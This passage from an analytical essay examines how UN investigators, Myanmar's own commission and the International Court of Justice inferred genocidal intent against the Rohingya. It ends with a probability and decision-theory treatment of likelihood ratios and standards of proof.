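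In 2018 the mission recommended that an international tribunal investigate and prosecute named generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. This was consistent with the looser test. The ICC's Appeals Chamber had held that prosecutors at this early stage need not rule out every reasonable alternative. They can then seek military orders, intercepted messages and insider testimony, none of which the mission could compel anyone to provide.

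The mission's 2019 conclusion that Myanmar bore state responsibility is harder to defend in this way, because it went beyond identifying suspects for a court to try. None of the considerations the mission listed that year helps distinguish destruction from expulsion.

### Darfur and Gaza

Another UN inquiry had considered a similar campaign and reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2005 a commission set up at the Security Council's request reported on Darfur, where Sudanese forces and allied Janjaweed militias had killed villagers and driven them from their homes. It found that genocidal intent appeared to be missing, "at least as far as the central Government authorities are concerned". Those who planned the attacks had "pursued the intent to drive the victims from their homes", mainly for counter-insurgency, according to JURIST's *Darfur genocide inquiry report* (2005).

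The commission rebutted Sudan's counter-insurgency defence and stressed that the crimes in Darfur might be "no less serious and heinous than genocide", according to UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur*. It also thought that some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent. It gave the UN Secretary-General a sealed list of suspects and recommended that the ICC try them, as PBS News Hour's *U.N. Report Refers Sudanese War Crimes to International Criminal Court* (2005) reported. In effect, the commission accepted unlawful counter-insurgency as a reasonable explanation for Darfur, an explanation the mission later did not test for Rakhine State.

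Eric Reeves (2005), a critic of Sudan's government, called this part of the commission's report "dismayingly incompetent and tendentious" and accused the commission of destroying a distinction it had drawn itself. The passage does seem to confuse motive with intent. A government that wants to defeat a rebellion could try to do so either by expelling the population that supports the rebels or by destroying that population, so a counter-insurgency motive does not rule out genocide.

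Some of the commission's supporting evidence was also weak. The commission counted it in the government's favour that displaced people were living in camps where aid could reach them. But the report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (2005) also describes the camp at Fata Borno, where the police showed no interest in stopping the Janjaweed from shooting at anyone who tried to leave a confined area.

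Five years later, ICC judges found reasonable grounds to charge al-Bashir with genocide in the same conflict. Their evidence covered events up to 2008, so the two findings do not rest on the same facts. The legal questions also differed. The commission asked which explanation best fitted government policy, while the judges only had to decide whether genocide was a reasonable explanation.

In September 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. One of its three members, Christopher Sidoti, had served on the Myanmar mission. The commission found the same four kinds of genocidal act that the mission had found in Myanmar, but it went further on intent by treating statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence and explicitly applying the Court's strict test to Israel's conduct. It found that genocidal intent was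 the only reasonable inference from that conduct, which it said included imposing starvation and inhumane living conditions.

Israel rejected the report as false and distorted and called for the commission's abolition. It says it is fighting Hamas, which led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and does not seek to destroy the Palestinians. Myanmar offered the same kind of rival explanation. Under the strict test, the commission's inference fails if Israel's explanation can reasonably account for the conduct without genocidal intent. The commission therefore took on a heavier burden than the mission had in 2018, even though both worked from outside and below the criminal standard of proof. South Africa's case against Israel before the Court raises the same question, and there the evidence must be fully conclusive.

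### Myanmar's own commission

Myanmar's government set up the Independent Commission of Enquiry (ICOE) in July 2018, a few weeks before the mission published its main report. Rosario Manalo, a former Filipino diplomat, chaired it. The other members were Kenzo Oshima, a former Japanese diplomat, and two people from Myanmar. Unlike the mission, the ICOE could work inside Rakhine State and question members of the security forces.

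The ICOE delivered its report on 20 January 2020, three days before the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts. The commission found that war crimes and serious human rights violations had probably taken place, and that members of the security forces had killed innocent villagers and destroyed homes. But it described the events as an internal armed conflict that ARSA had provoked, dismissed the allegations of gang rape and found no sign of genocidal intent.

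Critics had doubted the ICOE's independence from the start. At its first press conference, Manalo promised no "finger-pointing". One of its members from Myanmar, Aung Tun Thet, had coordinated the government's rebuilding programme in Rakhine State and had publicly denied ethnic cleansing. Human rights groups objected that the ICOE had not interviewed the refugees in Bangladesh, who included most of the surviving witnesses.

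The admission of war crimes is the most credible part of the ICOE's findings, because a commission appointed by the government had little reason to invent it. It also contradicts the military's claim that its troops had behaved properly. The denial of genocidal intent is much weaker evidence. A failure to find something counts against its existence only if the investigators looked where it was likely to be. For genocidal intent, that meant examining the army's orders and communications, questioning commanders about the killing of captives, and hearing the survivors of the worst massacres. The ICOE's access gave it a better chance than the mission had of doing the first two. But the government initially published only a summary with annexes, so outsiders could not judge how thoroughly the ICOE had searched.

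## How the International Court of Justice tested the inference in 2026

The ICOE, which worked inside Rakhine State, found no genocidal intent, while the mission inferred it from outside the country. Neither had needed to defend its conclusion against opposing lawyers. The parties argued over the evidence at the Court's hearings in January 2026, where The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. Eleven other states intervened to argue about how to interpret the Genocide Convention.

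### Myanmar's attack on the mission's reports

In Bosnia's case in 2007, the Court had said that it judges a report by who produced it and whether they were neutral, how they produced it, and what kind of material it contains. Myanmar attacked the mission's reports on all three counts and added that the mission had never entered the country. Ko Ko Hlaing, the minister who represented Myanmar, called the mission's report "neither reliable nor objective", according to Impunity Watch. Myanmar did not deny the killings, only that they were carried out with genocidal intent.

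The complaint about the source has some merit. The Human Rights Council is a political body, and in its resolution it instructed the mission to investigate violations by the security forces. The mission also investigated ARSA, but the army was its main subject from the beginning. The complaint about quality is also partly fair, since the mission kept summary records of its interviews rather than signed statements and withheld its witnesses' names.

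The complaint about the mission's lack of access is the weakest, because Myanmar itself had refused access. This could still make the findings less reliable, since the mission knew less about the army's orders than an inquiry with access might have learned. Myanmar could fairly ask the judges to take this gap into account, but not to accept its own version of events as a substitute for the missing evidence.

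The Gambia used the mission's reports as only part of its evidence. Its justice minister, Dawda Jallow, told the Court that his government had sued "after reviewing credible reports" and that the case was about "real people, real stories" (UN News, 2026). The Gambia then asked the judges to infer intent from the pattern of conduct. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, it used four indicators from the Croatian judgment: the scale, nature and gravity of the acts, and the specific targeting of a protected group. Three eyewitnesses could describe what happened in their own villages but could not establish scale, so The Gambia still needed the mission, which had verified attacks in 54 places.

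### How much weight the judges gave the UN evidence

The Court refused to disregard the mission. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, summarised the ruling in the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. The judges thought the mission's lower standard of proof called for some caution, but they found its method rigorous and its reports on the whole more credible than similar sources the Court had relied on in earlier cases.

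This ruling let the judges use the mission's evidence without adopting its conclusions. The mission often gathered more evidence than its standard required, as it did at Min Gyi. Its findings therefore call for more caution where it accepted a single account, as it did for some of the rapes.

The Court gave "considerable weight" to evidence from the Mechanism, which works to the standard of a criminal trial. The Mechanism had given both sides the same package:

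- 40 detailed witness statements
- nine analytical reports, on subjects such as hate speech on Facebook, the army's Western Command and ARSA's weapons
- records of two meetings with military defectors
- a sworn statement by its head, Nicholas Koumjian

The Mechanism credits its "demanding methodology" for the weight that the judges gave its witness statements and six of its analytical reports. It chose which material to share, leaving out anything that might endanger a source, and describes the selection as a small but representative part of its collection. Neither party could search the rest to check that claim, which is a limitation. However, the selection included a report on ARSA's weapons, which was at least as likely to help Myanmar as to harm it.

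In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court relied on the judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose judges had heard witnesses under cross-examination and decided the facts beyond reasonable doubt. For Myanmar it relied mainly on UN investigators, as Milanovic pointed out on the day of the judgment. This gave the Court a weaker basis for the facts but left it freer to decide on intent, because it had no comparable set of criminal judgments to stay consistent with. In 2007, the tribunal's failure to convict anyone of genocide outside Srebrenica had counted against Bosnia.

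The Court kept its standard of proof, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth, who voted with the majority on genocide, had invited it to reconsider. The Court repeated that a charge of genocide requires fully conclusive evidence, and that the certainty required depends on how serious the allegation is.

### What a refusal to co-operate can prove

A state that controls the evidence can make a case against it very hard to prove. The Court addressed this problem in its first judgment on the merits, the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove directly that Albania had known about them. The Court held that a state in this position may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It inferred that Albania had known, because Albania watched that coast so closely that nobody could have laid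 the mines unnoticed. But it required such inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt, so a state's lack of access to evidence does not lower the standard of proof it must meet.

In its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court considered Myanmar's non-co-operation as a separate question of proof, after the witnesses, the UN reports and the other evidence. It also ruled that Myanmar had violated the January 2020 order to preserve evidence. According to Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, the Court found that the military had burned bodies and razed places where it had killed people.

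The destruction of evidence is a good reason to doubt an innocent explanation, because an army that had fought lawfully would have wanted investigators to see the sites. It also weakens some of Myanmar's objections, such as the complaint that the death toll is an estimate, because Myanmar's own soldiers burned the bodies.

Myanmar's silence is much less useful for deciding between expulsion and destruction, because an army guilty of either would have had crimes to hide. An order to drive people out without killing them would have helped Myanmar's defence a great deal, since the Court could rule only on breaches of the Genocide Convention. But in November 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing for deportation and persecution, and the same order would have been evidence against him there. The generals therefore had reason to withhold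 such an order if one existed.

### The evidence of intent

The judges arranged the evidence of intent in four groups. These groups closely follow a list that appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal drew up in 2001 in the case of Goran Jelisić, a Bosnian Serb who had murdered prisoners at Brčko. The tribunal acquitted Jelisić of genocide, which shows that the list is only a guide to where judges should look for evidence of intent.

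| Group | What the Court considered under it | What it can show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier operations against the Rohingya, forcible displacement | Long-standing hostility to the group |
| Selective targeting | The choice of Rohingya villages and victims; burning and razing, with other communities settled on the land | Attackers chose victims because they were Rohingya |
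| Acts that violate the group's foundations | Sexual violence and the targeting of children | Harm to the group's survival and future |
| System and scale | How organised and how extensive the attacks were | Commanders directed or accepted them |

The mission had relied on much the same evidence but divided it differently, treating the words of commanders and soldiers as a separate indicator. The ICJ judgment does not list them as a separate factor, and its factual findings on hate speech concern Min Aung Hlaing, the Tatmadaw and a network of military Facebook pages. This improves on the mission's analysis, which also drew on monks and party politicians whose intent did not automatically count as the state's. The Mechanism's report on Facebook, which the mission did not have in 2018, covered this kind of military content.

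The most notable addition to the Court's earlier approach is general context. *Kontext Als Absicht* ("Context as Intent") (Theilen, 2026) points out that in 2015 the Court saw no need to debate the "political and historical origins" of the war in Croatia. Theilen thinks the Court still builds mainly on its earlier reading of the Convention but places the emphasis differently. Critics have long complained that the law of genocide treats single attacks in isolation from a history of oppression. Theilen thinks the Court showed more awareness of that problem in its 2026 judgment but did not solve it.

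Including forcible displacement in the context is harder to justify. An army that systematically drives a group from its homes is clearly hostile to that group, so displacement belongs in any description of the background. But the main rival explanation was that the army intended to expel the group, and the expulsion of 700,000 people fits that explanation just as well as it fits genocidal intent. It can support the inference of genocidal intent only in combination with evidence that an intent to expel would not predict.

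Selective targeting and the settlement of other communities on the cleared land also do not show what was supposed to happen to the people who had lived there. The targeting helps to prove that the attackers acted against the Rohingya "as such", and the settlement shows that the state meant the change to last.

The third group comes closer to the point in dispute. The idea of acts that violate a group's foundations appears in the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1996 decision on Karadžić, which the mission had also relied on. The idea is useful if "foundations" means what a group needs to survive physically, and killing children fits that reading well. When applied to sexual violence, it can extend to the social and cultural destruction that both sides accepted was outside the definition. The dissenting judges accused the majority of reading "destruction" too flexibly. Milanovic found only "a bit of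 interpretative loosening" and concluded that the definition was the same as in earlier cases.

System and scale were also central to The Gambia's case. The evidence of organisation is strong, but the evidence on scale can support either side. The Court accepted that at least 10,000 people had died within weeks in a small area, but nearly 725,000 had reached Bangladesh by August 2018, roughly 72 for every person killed. The Court had counted a similar death toll against the claim in Croatia's case, so the toll alone cannot explain the different result.

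### How the majority dealt with the rival explanations

The mission had answered the rival explanations in five paragraphs. The Court discussed them in 25, after six paragraphs on the test that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference.

The judges accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts. But they found many features of the army's response "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. This finding goes further than the mission's reply, which had left open the possibility that the army was waging an illegal counter-insurgency campaign.

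The circumstances of most of the killings support this finding. As Milanovic noted, the vast majority of the victims were already in the army's power, so Myanmar could not plausibly present their deaths as a consequence of fighting. The Court also clarified that a killing can be an act of genocide whether or not the laws of war forbid it, but that whether an army followed those laws can help to show what it intended. An army that kills civilians while attacking an armed enemy may have a military aim, but it is much harder to find one when soldiers shoot men who have been tied up.

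Expulsion was the more difficult explanation to address, because the army clearly wanted the Rohingya gone. The majority held that genocidal intent can coexist with compatible intents, including an intent to expel. Milanovic thought this was obviously right and found it "frankly astonishing" how much confusion there had been about it.

The dissenters agreed with that principle, so it cannot have decided the case. Klamberg argues that courts need to ask first whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. His method works well for lawful counter-insurgency, which excludes genocidal intent but has little evidence behind it. For expulsion, the answer depends on how one states the explanation. A great deal of evidence supports the explanation that the army wanted to expel the Rohingya, but this does not exclude an intent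 to destroy them as well. The explanation would exclude that intent if it added that the army killed only as a means of expulsion, and the majority had to find this second version unreasonable.

The best evidence against it is the killing of people the army had already captured, including small children, and of people who were already leaving. The Court made separate factual findings on the attacks on children and on fleeing Rohingya. Based on all the evidence, the majority said it was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy the Rohingya living in northern Rakhine, who were a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population.

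### Six judges who disagreed

The Court voted separately on each of The Gambia's claims.

| Claim | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | Proved | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | Proved | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | Proved | 11 to 4 |
| It failed to pass the laws that the Convention requires | Proved | 14 to 1 |
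| It directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide | Not proved | 14 to 1 |

At least two judges who did not find that Myanmar had committed genocide therefore agreed that it had broken its duty to punish. The Court used the military's hate speech as evidence of hostility, but in the vote on incitement, nearly all the judges refused to treat it as a call to private persons to commit genocide.

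Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. Myanmar had chosen Kress as a temporary judge, and The Gambia had chosen Navi Pillay, who voted with the majority. The permanent judges split eight to five. The Court is not usually so divided, and according to Milanovic it works hard to reach consensus in cases of this importance. He also noted that the dissenters included the judges who had sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases.

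The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they argued that even if all the UN evidence were fully proven, genocidal intent would not be the only reasonable explanation, because forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain what the army did.

The mission had handled these two explanations worst, and they are stronger together. Revenge for ARSA's attacks does not explain facts such as the months of burning and the new houses for other communities, but a wish to expel the Rohingya could. An army that wanted both to punish the Rohingya and to get rid of them would have behaved much as the Tatmadaw did.

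Even this combined explanation does not easily account for why units under central control killed infants in village after village. Anyone who finds that decisive will agree with the majority. But soldiers also let some groups of Rohingya go, which supports the dissenters' view.

If six of fifteen senior judges consider another explanation reasonable, it seems odd to call genocide the only reasonable inference. Legally, the Court decides what is reasonable, and it decides by majority. Criminal courts with several judges also convict people by divided votes. The majority's decision settles what Myanmar must do, but anyone weighing the same evidence still has reason to be less certain than "fully convinced", because so many judges disagreed.

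### The mission and the Court compared

The Court confirmed most of what the mission had found, with one clear exception.

| Question | The mission | The Court |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2017 | "Up to 10,000" as a conservative estimate, then more than 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| Villages partly or wholly destroyed | At least 392 | About 392 |
| Killing and serious harm | Found | Found |
| Destructive conditions of life | Found | Found |
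| Measures to prevent births | Found | Not conclusively proved |
| Genocidal intent | Factors allowing the inference were present | Fully convinced |
| Who was responsible | Six generals to investigate (2018), and the state (2019) | The state |

The finding on births was one of the mission's weakest, and the Court's refusal to follow it shows that the higher standard had some effect. The judgment still includes the restrictions on marriage and childbirth among the laws that discriminated against the Rohingya, so evidence that failed to prove one genocidal act could form part of the background to the others.

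The finding on conditions of life is more surprising because the Court had never made such a finding before. It also depends on a judgment about purpose, so the dissenters' doubts about intent apply to it too.

The Court made a much stronger claim about intent than the mission had in 2018. The judgment supports the mission's later conclusion that the state was responsible, but it does not show that the mission had good enough reasons when it reached that conclusion. The Court had the Mechanism's evidence and two rounds of argument from both sides, and it examined the rival explanations at much greater length than the mission had.

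The Court also did not decide whether any of the six generals is guilty. It ordered Myanmar to investigate everyone reasonably suspected of acts of genocide and to prosecute them if the evidence warrants it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar must also make it safe for displaced Rohingya to come home, return their property or provide a substitute, and compensate them for any remaining loss. The Court set a two-year deadline for a progress report that includes Myanmar's compensation plan.

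### Did the Court make genocide easier to prove?

An analysis published in Opinio Juris before the judgment predicted that holding a state responsible for committing genocide would be "a genuine jurisprudential rupture". Whether it was one depends on which part of the law is meant. Martin (2026) warns in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that debates about proving genocide tend to confuse the standard of proof, the rule for drawing inferences, and whether intent means purpose or only knowledge of the consequences.

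The Court formally kept the first two. Milanovic also found no new definition of genocidal intent, and he saw a clear break with earlier judgments only on the duty to prevent genocide. But he considered the Court's overall assessment of the evidence "substantially more flexible than it was in the past". He therefore saw some truth, as a description, in the dissenters' charge that the majority had kept the old tests in name but weakened them in practice. He still thought the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole, but left open whether he would have decided the case the same way.

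Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany were more critical. They argued in Just Security that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection. Their worry has a clear basis in the judgment, which includes displacement, burned villages and resettlement, the usual features of ethnic cleansing, among the factors that support genocidal intent. If the inference relies heavily on these three, most violent expulsions with a high death toll could qualify as genocide.

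That would be a smaller problem if the inference rested mainly on the killing of captives and children, and the rest only provided context. One way to check is to apply the same reasoning to Bosnia in 1992, where Serb forces also killed prisoners and drove out whole communities. In 2007 the Court found no genocidal intent behind those acts. Milanovic thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether the Bosnian and Croatian cases would have been decided differently under the 2026 approach. If nobody can tell, the test gives future courts less guidance than its strict wording suggests.

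The question matters most for South Africa's case against Israel. Martin wrote that a more relaxed standard for Myanmar would make a finding against Israel more likely. But the comparison is limited because, according to Milanovic, hostilities caused most of the deaths in Gaza, whereas most of the Rohingya victims were under their killers' control. He also pointed out that the Court's judges change over time, which matters after such a close vote.

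Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair the next day, as AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of experts, welcomed the ruling in *The ICJ's Historic Genocide Judgment on Myanmar Demands Justice for the Rohingya* (2026). It called on other countries and the National Unity Government, which opposes the military, to implement the judgment together with the Rohingya.

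### How independently the Court confirmed the mission's findings

The Court's judgment is an imperfect check on the mission because the Court only partly started again with different evidence.

The totals for deaths and villages are the clearest case of repetition. The figure of 392 villages comes from UNOSAT's analysis for the mission, and the Court's estimate of at least 10,000 deaths closely matches the mission's. The Court's repetition of these numbers shows that the judges found them credible after hearing Myanmar's objections, but it is not a second count.

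The confirmation is better for the attacks themselves. The Court examined Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu in most detail, then several other places. It could use the Mechanism's statements, which investigators had taken to a higher standard than the mission's interviews, and it heard three eyewitnesses in person. However, some of these people may also have spoken to the mission, and outsiders can't check because of confidentiality. Nearly all the survivors who could testify had fled to the same camps, so any story that spread there could have reached both bodies. The Mechanism had also taken over the mission's evidence.

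The hearings subjected the evidence to a challenge the mission could never provide, because Myanmar had lawyers, six years to prepare and a strong interest in exposing errors. An account of a massacre that survives such a challenge deserves more confidence than one nobody has contested. Even the dissenters were prepared to argue on the assumption that the UN's facts were right.

The confirmation is weakest on intent, the finding that most needed it. The two defectors are the only former soldiers whose accounts the Mechanism lists among its material, and it provided records of meetings with them rather than detailed witness statements. Otherwise the judges inferred what commanders wanted largely as the mission had, from what their soldiers did. The nine judges in the majority carefully reassessed largely the same evidence, and six judges dissented.

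## Which evidence separates one explanation from another

The six dissenting judges argued that the facts would not prove genocidal intent even if the UN investigators had every one of them right. They therefore disagreed with the majority mostly about what the facts prove. Probability theory explains how people can agree on the evidence and still draw different conclusions from it, and it helps identify the kinds of evidence that could settle the disagreement.

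### Comparing two explanations

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable. Suppose an army that wants to destroy a group has an 80 per cent chance of killing captives on a large scale, while an army that only wants to drive the group out has a 20 per cent chance. Such killings then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an intent to destroy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using this ratio:

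posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable someone considers one explanation, compared with the other, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20 per cent, and odds of 9 to 1 mean 90 per cent. These probabilities are degrees of belief. Myanmar's commanders either intended to destroy the Rohingya or did not, but someone with incomplete evidence can be more or less confident that they did.

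The explanations need to be defined so that they don't overlap. An army can want both genocide and expulsion, so anyone who compares the two will wrongly count every sign of a wish to expel as evidence against genocide. The useful comparison is between an intent to destroy, with or without other aims, and a wish to expel or punish without an intent to destroy. Myanmar's official explanation, lawful counter-insurgency, is a third possibility.

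The table gives the chance of finding each kind of evidence under each explanation. All the percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Intent to destroy | Expulsion or punishment only | Lawful counter-insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned Rohingya villages beside intact villages of other groups | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| Repeated killing of captives | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Deliberate killing of small children in many places | 60% | 20% | 1% |
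| Repeated attacks on people already fleeing | 60% | 20% | 4% |

With these numbers, the burned villages favour an intent to destroy over lawful counter-insurgency by 30 to 1. But the likelihood ratio between an intent to destroy and an intent to expel or punish is 1, because an army would burn the villages in either case. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help distinguish these intents. The satellite images were the mission's most complete evidence, but if they had shown twice as many burned villages, the ratio would still have been 1.

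Killing captives, children and people in flight, however, fits poorly with a wish to expel. Reuters' *World Court finds Myanmar forces killed thousands of Rohingya, ruling ongoing* (2026) reports that the judges, reading out the ruling, said Myanmar's forces had committed "acts of extreme violence against children" and attacked Rohingya trying to reach Bangladesh. An army seeking to expel people might still shoot them as they left, in revenge or to make sure that nobody came back, so the table gives 20 per cent rather than zero.

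The Court found it difficult to explain the targeting of children except by their membership of the group, as deHahn noted in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (2026). This is good evidence that soldiers attacked the children because they were Rohingya, but it does not by itself show an intent to destroy the group, because an army expelling or punishing the Rohingya would also choose its victims for that reason.

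The dissenters' appeal to collective punishment can lower the likelihood ratio, even for a judge who accepts that soldiers killed captives. Suppose an army that only wants to expel people has a 10 per cent chance of repeatedly killing captives, and an army that also wants revenge has a 40 per cent chance. A judge who considers simple expulsion twice as likely as vengeful expulsion will put the average chance at 20 per cent, as in the table, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who is convinced that any expulsion would have been vengeful will put the chance at 40 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.

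### A worked example

Take a judge who has already considered the burned villages, the hate speech and the military build-up, and has ruled out lawful counter-insurgency. Before considering the killings, this judge puts the odds of an intent to destroy at 1 to 4. The killing of captives has a ratio of 4, and the killing of children and the attacks on people in flight have ratios of 3 each. If the three are independent, the judge can multiply them:

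1/4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, so the probability of an intent to destroy has risen from 20 to 90 per cent.

Multiplying is correct only if each indicator adds new information. In 1964 a Los Angeles robbery led to the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, who matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the probabilities of six features, including a man with a beard (1 in 10), a man with a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10). The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because such features tend to occur together, as beards and moustaches do.

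The three indicators in the example could go together as well. If soldiers have permission to terrorise a population, or a commander who doesn't care what they do, they may kill captives, children and people in flight without any plan to destroy the group. Someone who already knows that they killed captives should then be less surprised to learn that they also killed children. The correct calculation takes the indicators one at a time and asks how much each adds to those before it. The killing of captives might still have a ratio of 4, while the killing of children adds only 1.5 and the attacks on people in flight add nothing. Together they are worth 6 instead of 36:

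1/4 × 6 = 1.5

The odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. Two judges could agree on the facts of every killing and on the prior odds, yet differ on how much the indicators overlap. A judge who treats them as separate will be fairly confident of an intent to destroy, while one who thinks they largely overlap will consider it only somewhat more likely than not.

How much the real indicators overlap depends on where they come from. At Min Gyi, witnesses described the shooting of captive men and the killing of infants on the same morning, so one commander's decisions may explain both. Evidence from different villages, units and weeks is more independent, since one brutal officer cannot explain all of it, though a general order to terrorise the Rohingya could. The mission therefore needed to show both that the killings were too widespread to be one unit's excesses and that an aim to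 terrorise would not have produced them by itself.

Some evidence counts against genocidal intent. Soldiers let several groups of Rohingya go, which is more likely if the army only wanted them to leave. If these releases are twice as probable under expulsion or punishment as under genocide, their ratio is 1/2. The judge at 90 per cent should then go down to 82 per cent, and the one at 60 per cent to 43 per cent. A list of indicators of genocide, like the one the mission used, makes such evidence easy to leave out.

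### The starting odds

Two people can also disagree because they start from different odds. The independent indicators together multiply the odds by 36, so a judge who starts at 1 to 1 ends at a probability of 97 per cent, and one who starts at 1 to 20 ends at 64 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable way to set the prior odds that an army intends to exterminate a group. Armies have driven out populations far more often than they have tried to exterminate them, which suggests low odds. But an army with a long record of hostility to one group is not typical, so its odds may be higher. A judge might also start with low odds on principle, to protect the accused.

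Ignoring the prior odds leads to serious mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood at a crime scene that matches a suspect. The real source would certainly match, and an unrelated person has a 5 per cent chance of matching. If the suspect had only a 1 per cent chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that chance to about 17 per cent. Someone who ignored the prior odds might wrongly put it at 95 per cent. The mission also ignored the prior odds when it compared the authorities' actions to a check-list for genocide.

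The British case of Sally Clark shows a related error. Her two baby sons died within weeks of birth, in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. The multiplication was wrong because a family can have a genetic or environmental risk that affects both children. Even a correct figure would not have been enough, because the babies would have died under either explanation, so the deaths themselves have a likelihood ratio of 1. The jury needed to compare how rarely two babies in a family die naturally with how rarely a mother kills two of her babies. Similarly, it isn't enough to show that the violence of 2017 would be extraordinary for an army that only wanted to expel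 people, because campaigns to destroy a group are also extraordinary.

### When to act on a probability

Deciding how to act on uncertain evidence requires more than a probability. John Kaplan (1968) and Alan Cullison (1969) used decision theory to work out how sure a court should be, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who must act on such evidence.

Suppose an organisation may be hiding a prohibited activity, and let p be the probability that it is. Acting against an innocent organisation has a cost F (a false alarm). Failing to act against a guilty one has a cost M (a miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is therefore better when:

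p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

An unnecessary inspection usually does little harm compared with missing something dangerous. If it does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold for inspecting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A sanction does more harm to an innocent target and is harder to undo. If a wrongful sanction does 4 units of harm and a failure to sanction does 1, the threshold for a sanction is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. These harm figures are also invented. At a probability of 60 per cent, an inspection is clearly justified but a sanction is not. At 90 per cent, both are justified. The dispute over whether the indicators overlap would therefore strongly affect the decision to impose a sanction, but would not change the decision to inspect.

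The inspection example assumes that inspectors will find whatever is there. If they have only a one-in-three chance of finding it, an inspection prevents an average of 3 of the 9 units of harm. The threshold then rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent.

The threshold and the prior odds together determine how strong the evidence has to be. Gunther, a philosopher, derives both for a judge in a criminal trial. In the sanction example, the 80 per cent threshold corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so someone who starts at 1 to 4 needs evidence with a combined ratio of more than 16. The independent indicators have a combined ratio of 36, which is enough, but the overlapping ones reach only 6. Kaplow (2024) argues that tests based on likelihood ratios can clarify many legal standards, including the burden of proof, and notes that they are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

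The formula also raises a difficulty for the Court's principle that a more serious allegation requires more certainty. With genocide, both a false finding and a failure to recognise the crime do more harm than they would with a lesser breach. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. The principle is right only if the harm of a false finding grows faster than the harm of a miss, and this needs an argument. In practice, the standard may not change much between the gravest crimes. Marko Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, thinks the Court would also require fully conclusive evidence for crimes against humanity and war crimes.

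### What percentages judges give

Several surveys have asked judges to express standards of proof as percentages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 American trial judges, nearly all from state courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It compares their answers with those from two earlier surveys. In the older one, which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan described in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), about a third of 1,200 judges returned a form by post. In the other, McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982 and received 195 answers.

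| Standard | Average, 2016 | Standard deviation, 2016 | Earlier averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (to stop and frisk someone) | 42.1% | 22.5 | 30.9% |
| Probable cause (to arrest or search) | 49.7% | 16.6 | 45.5% |
| Preponderance of the evidence (to decide most civil cases) | 54.4% | 5.4 | 61.3% and 56.0% |
| Clear and convincing evidence (to end parental rights, for example) | 73.4% | 10.6 | none given |
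| Beyond reasonable doubt (to convict) | 90.1% | 7.0 | 89% and 90.3% |

The average for reasonable doubt barely changed in about 40 years. By the threshold formula, a judge who requires a 90 per cent probability of guilt considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer would give a similar threshold, 91 per cent, if it means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad.

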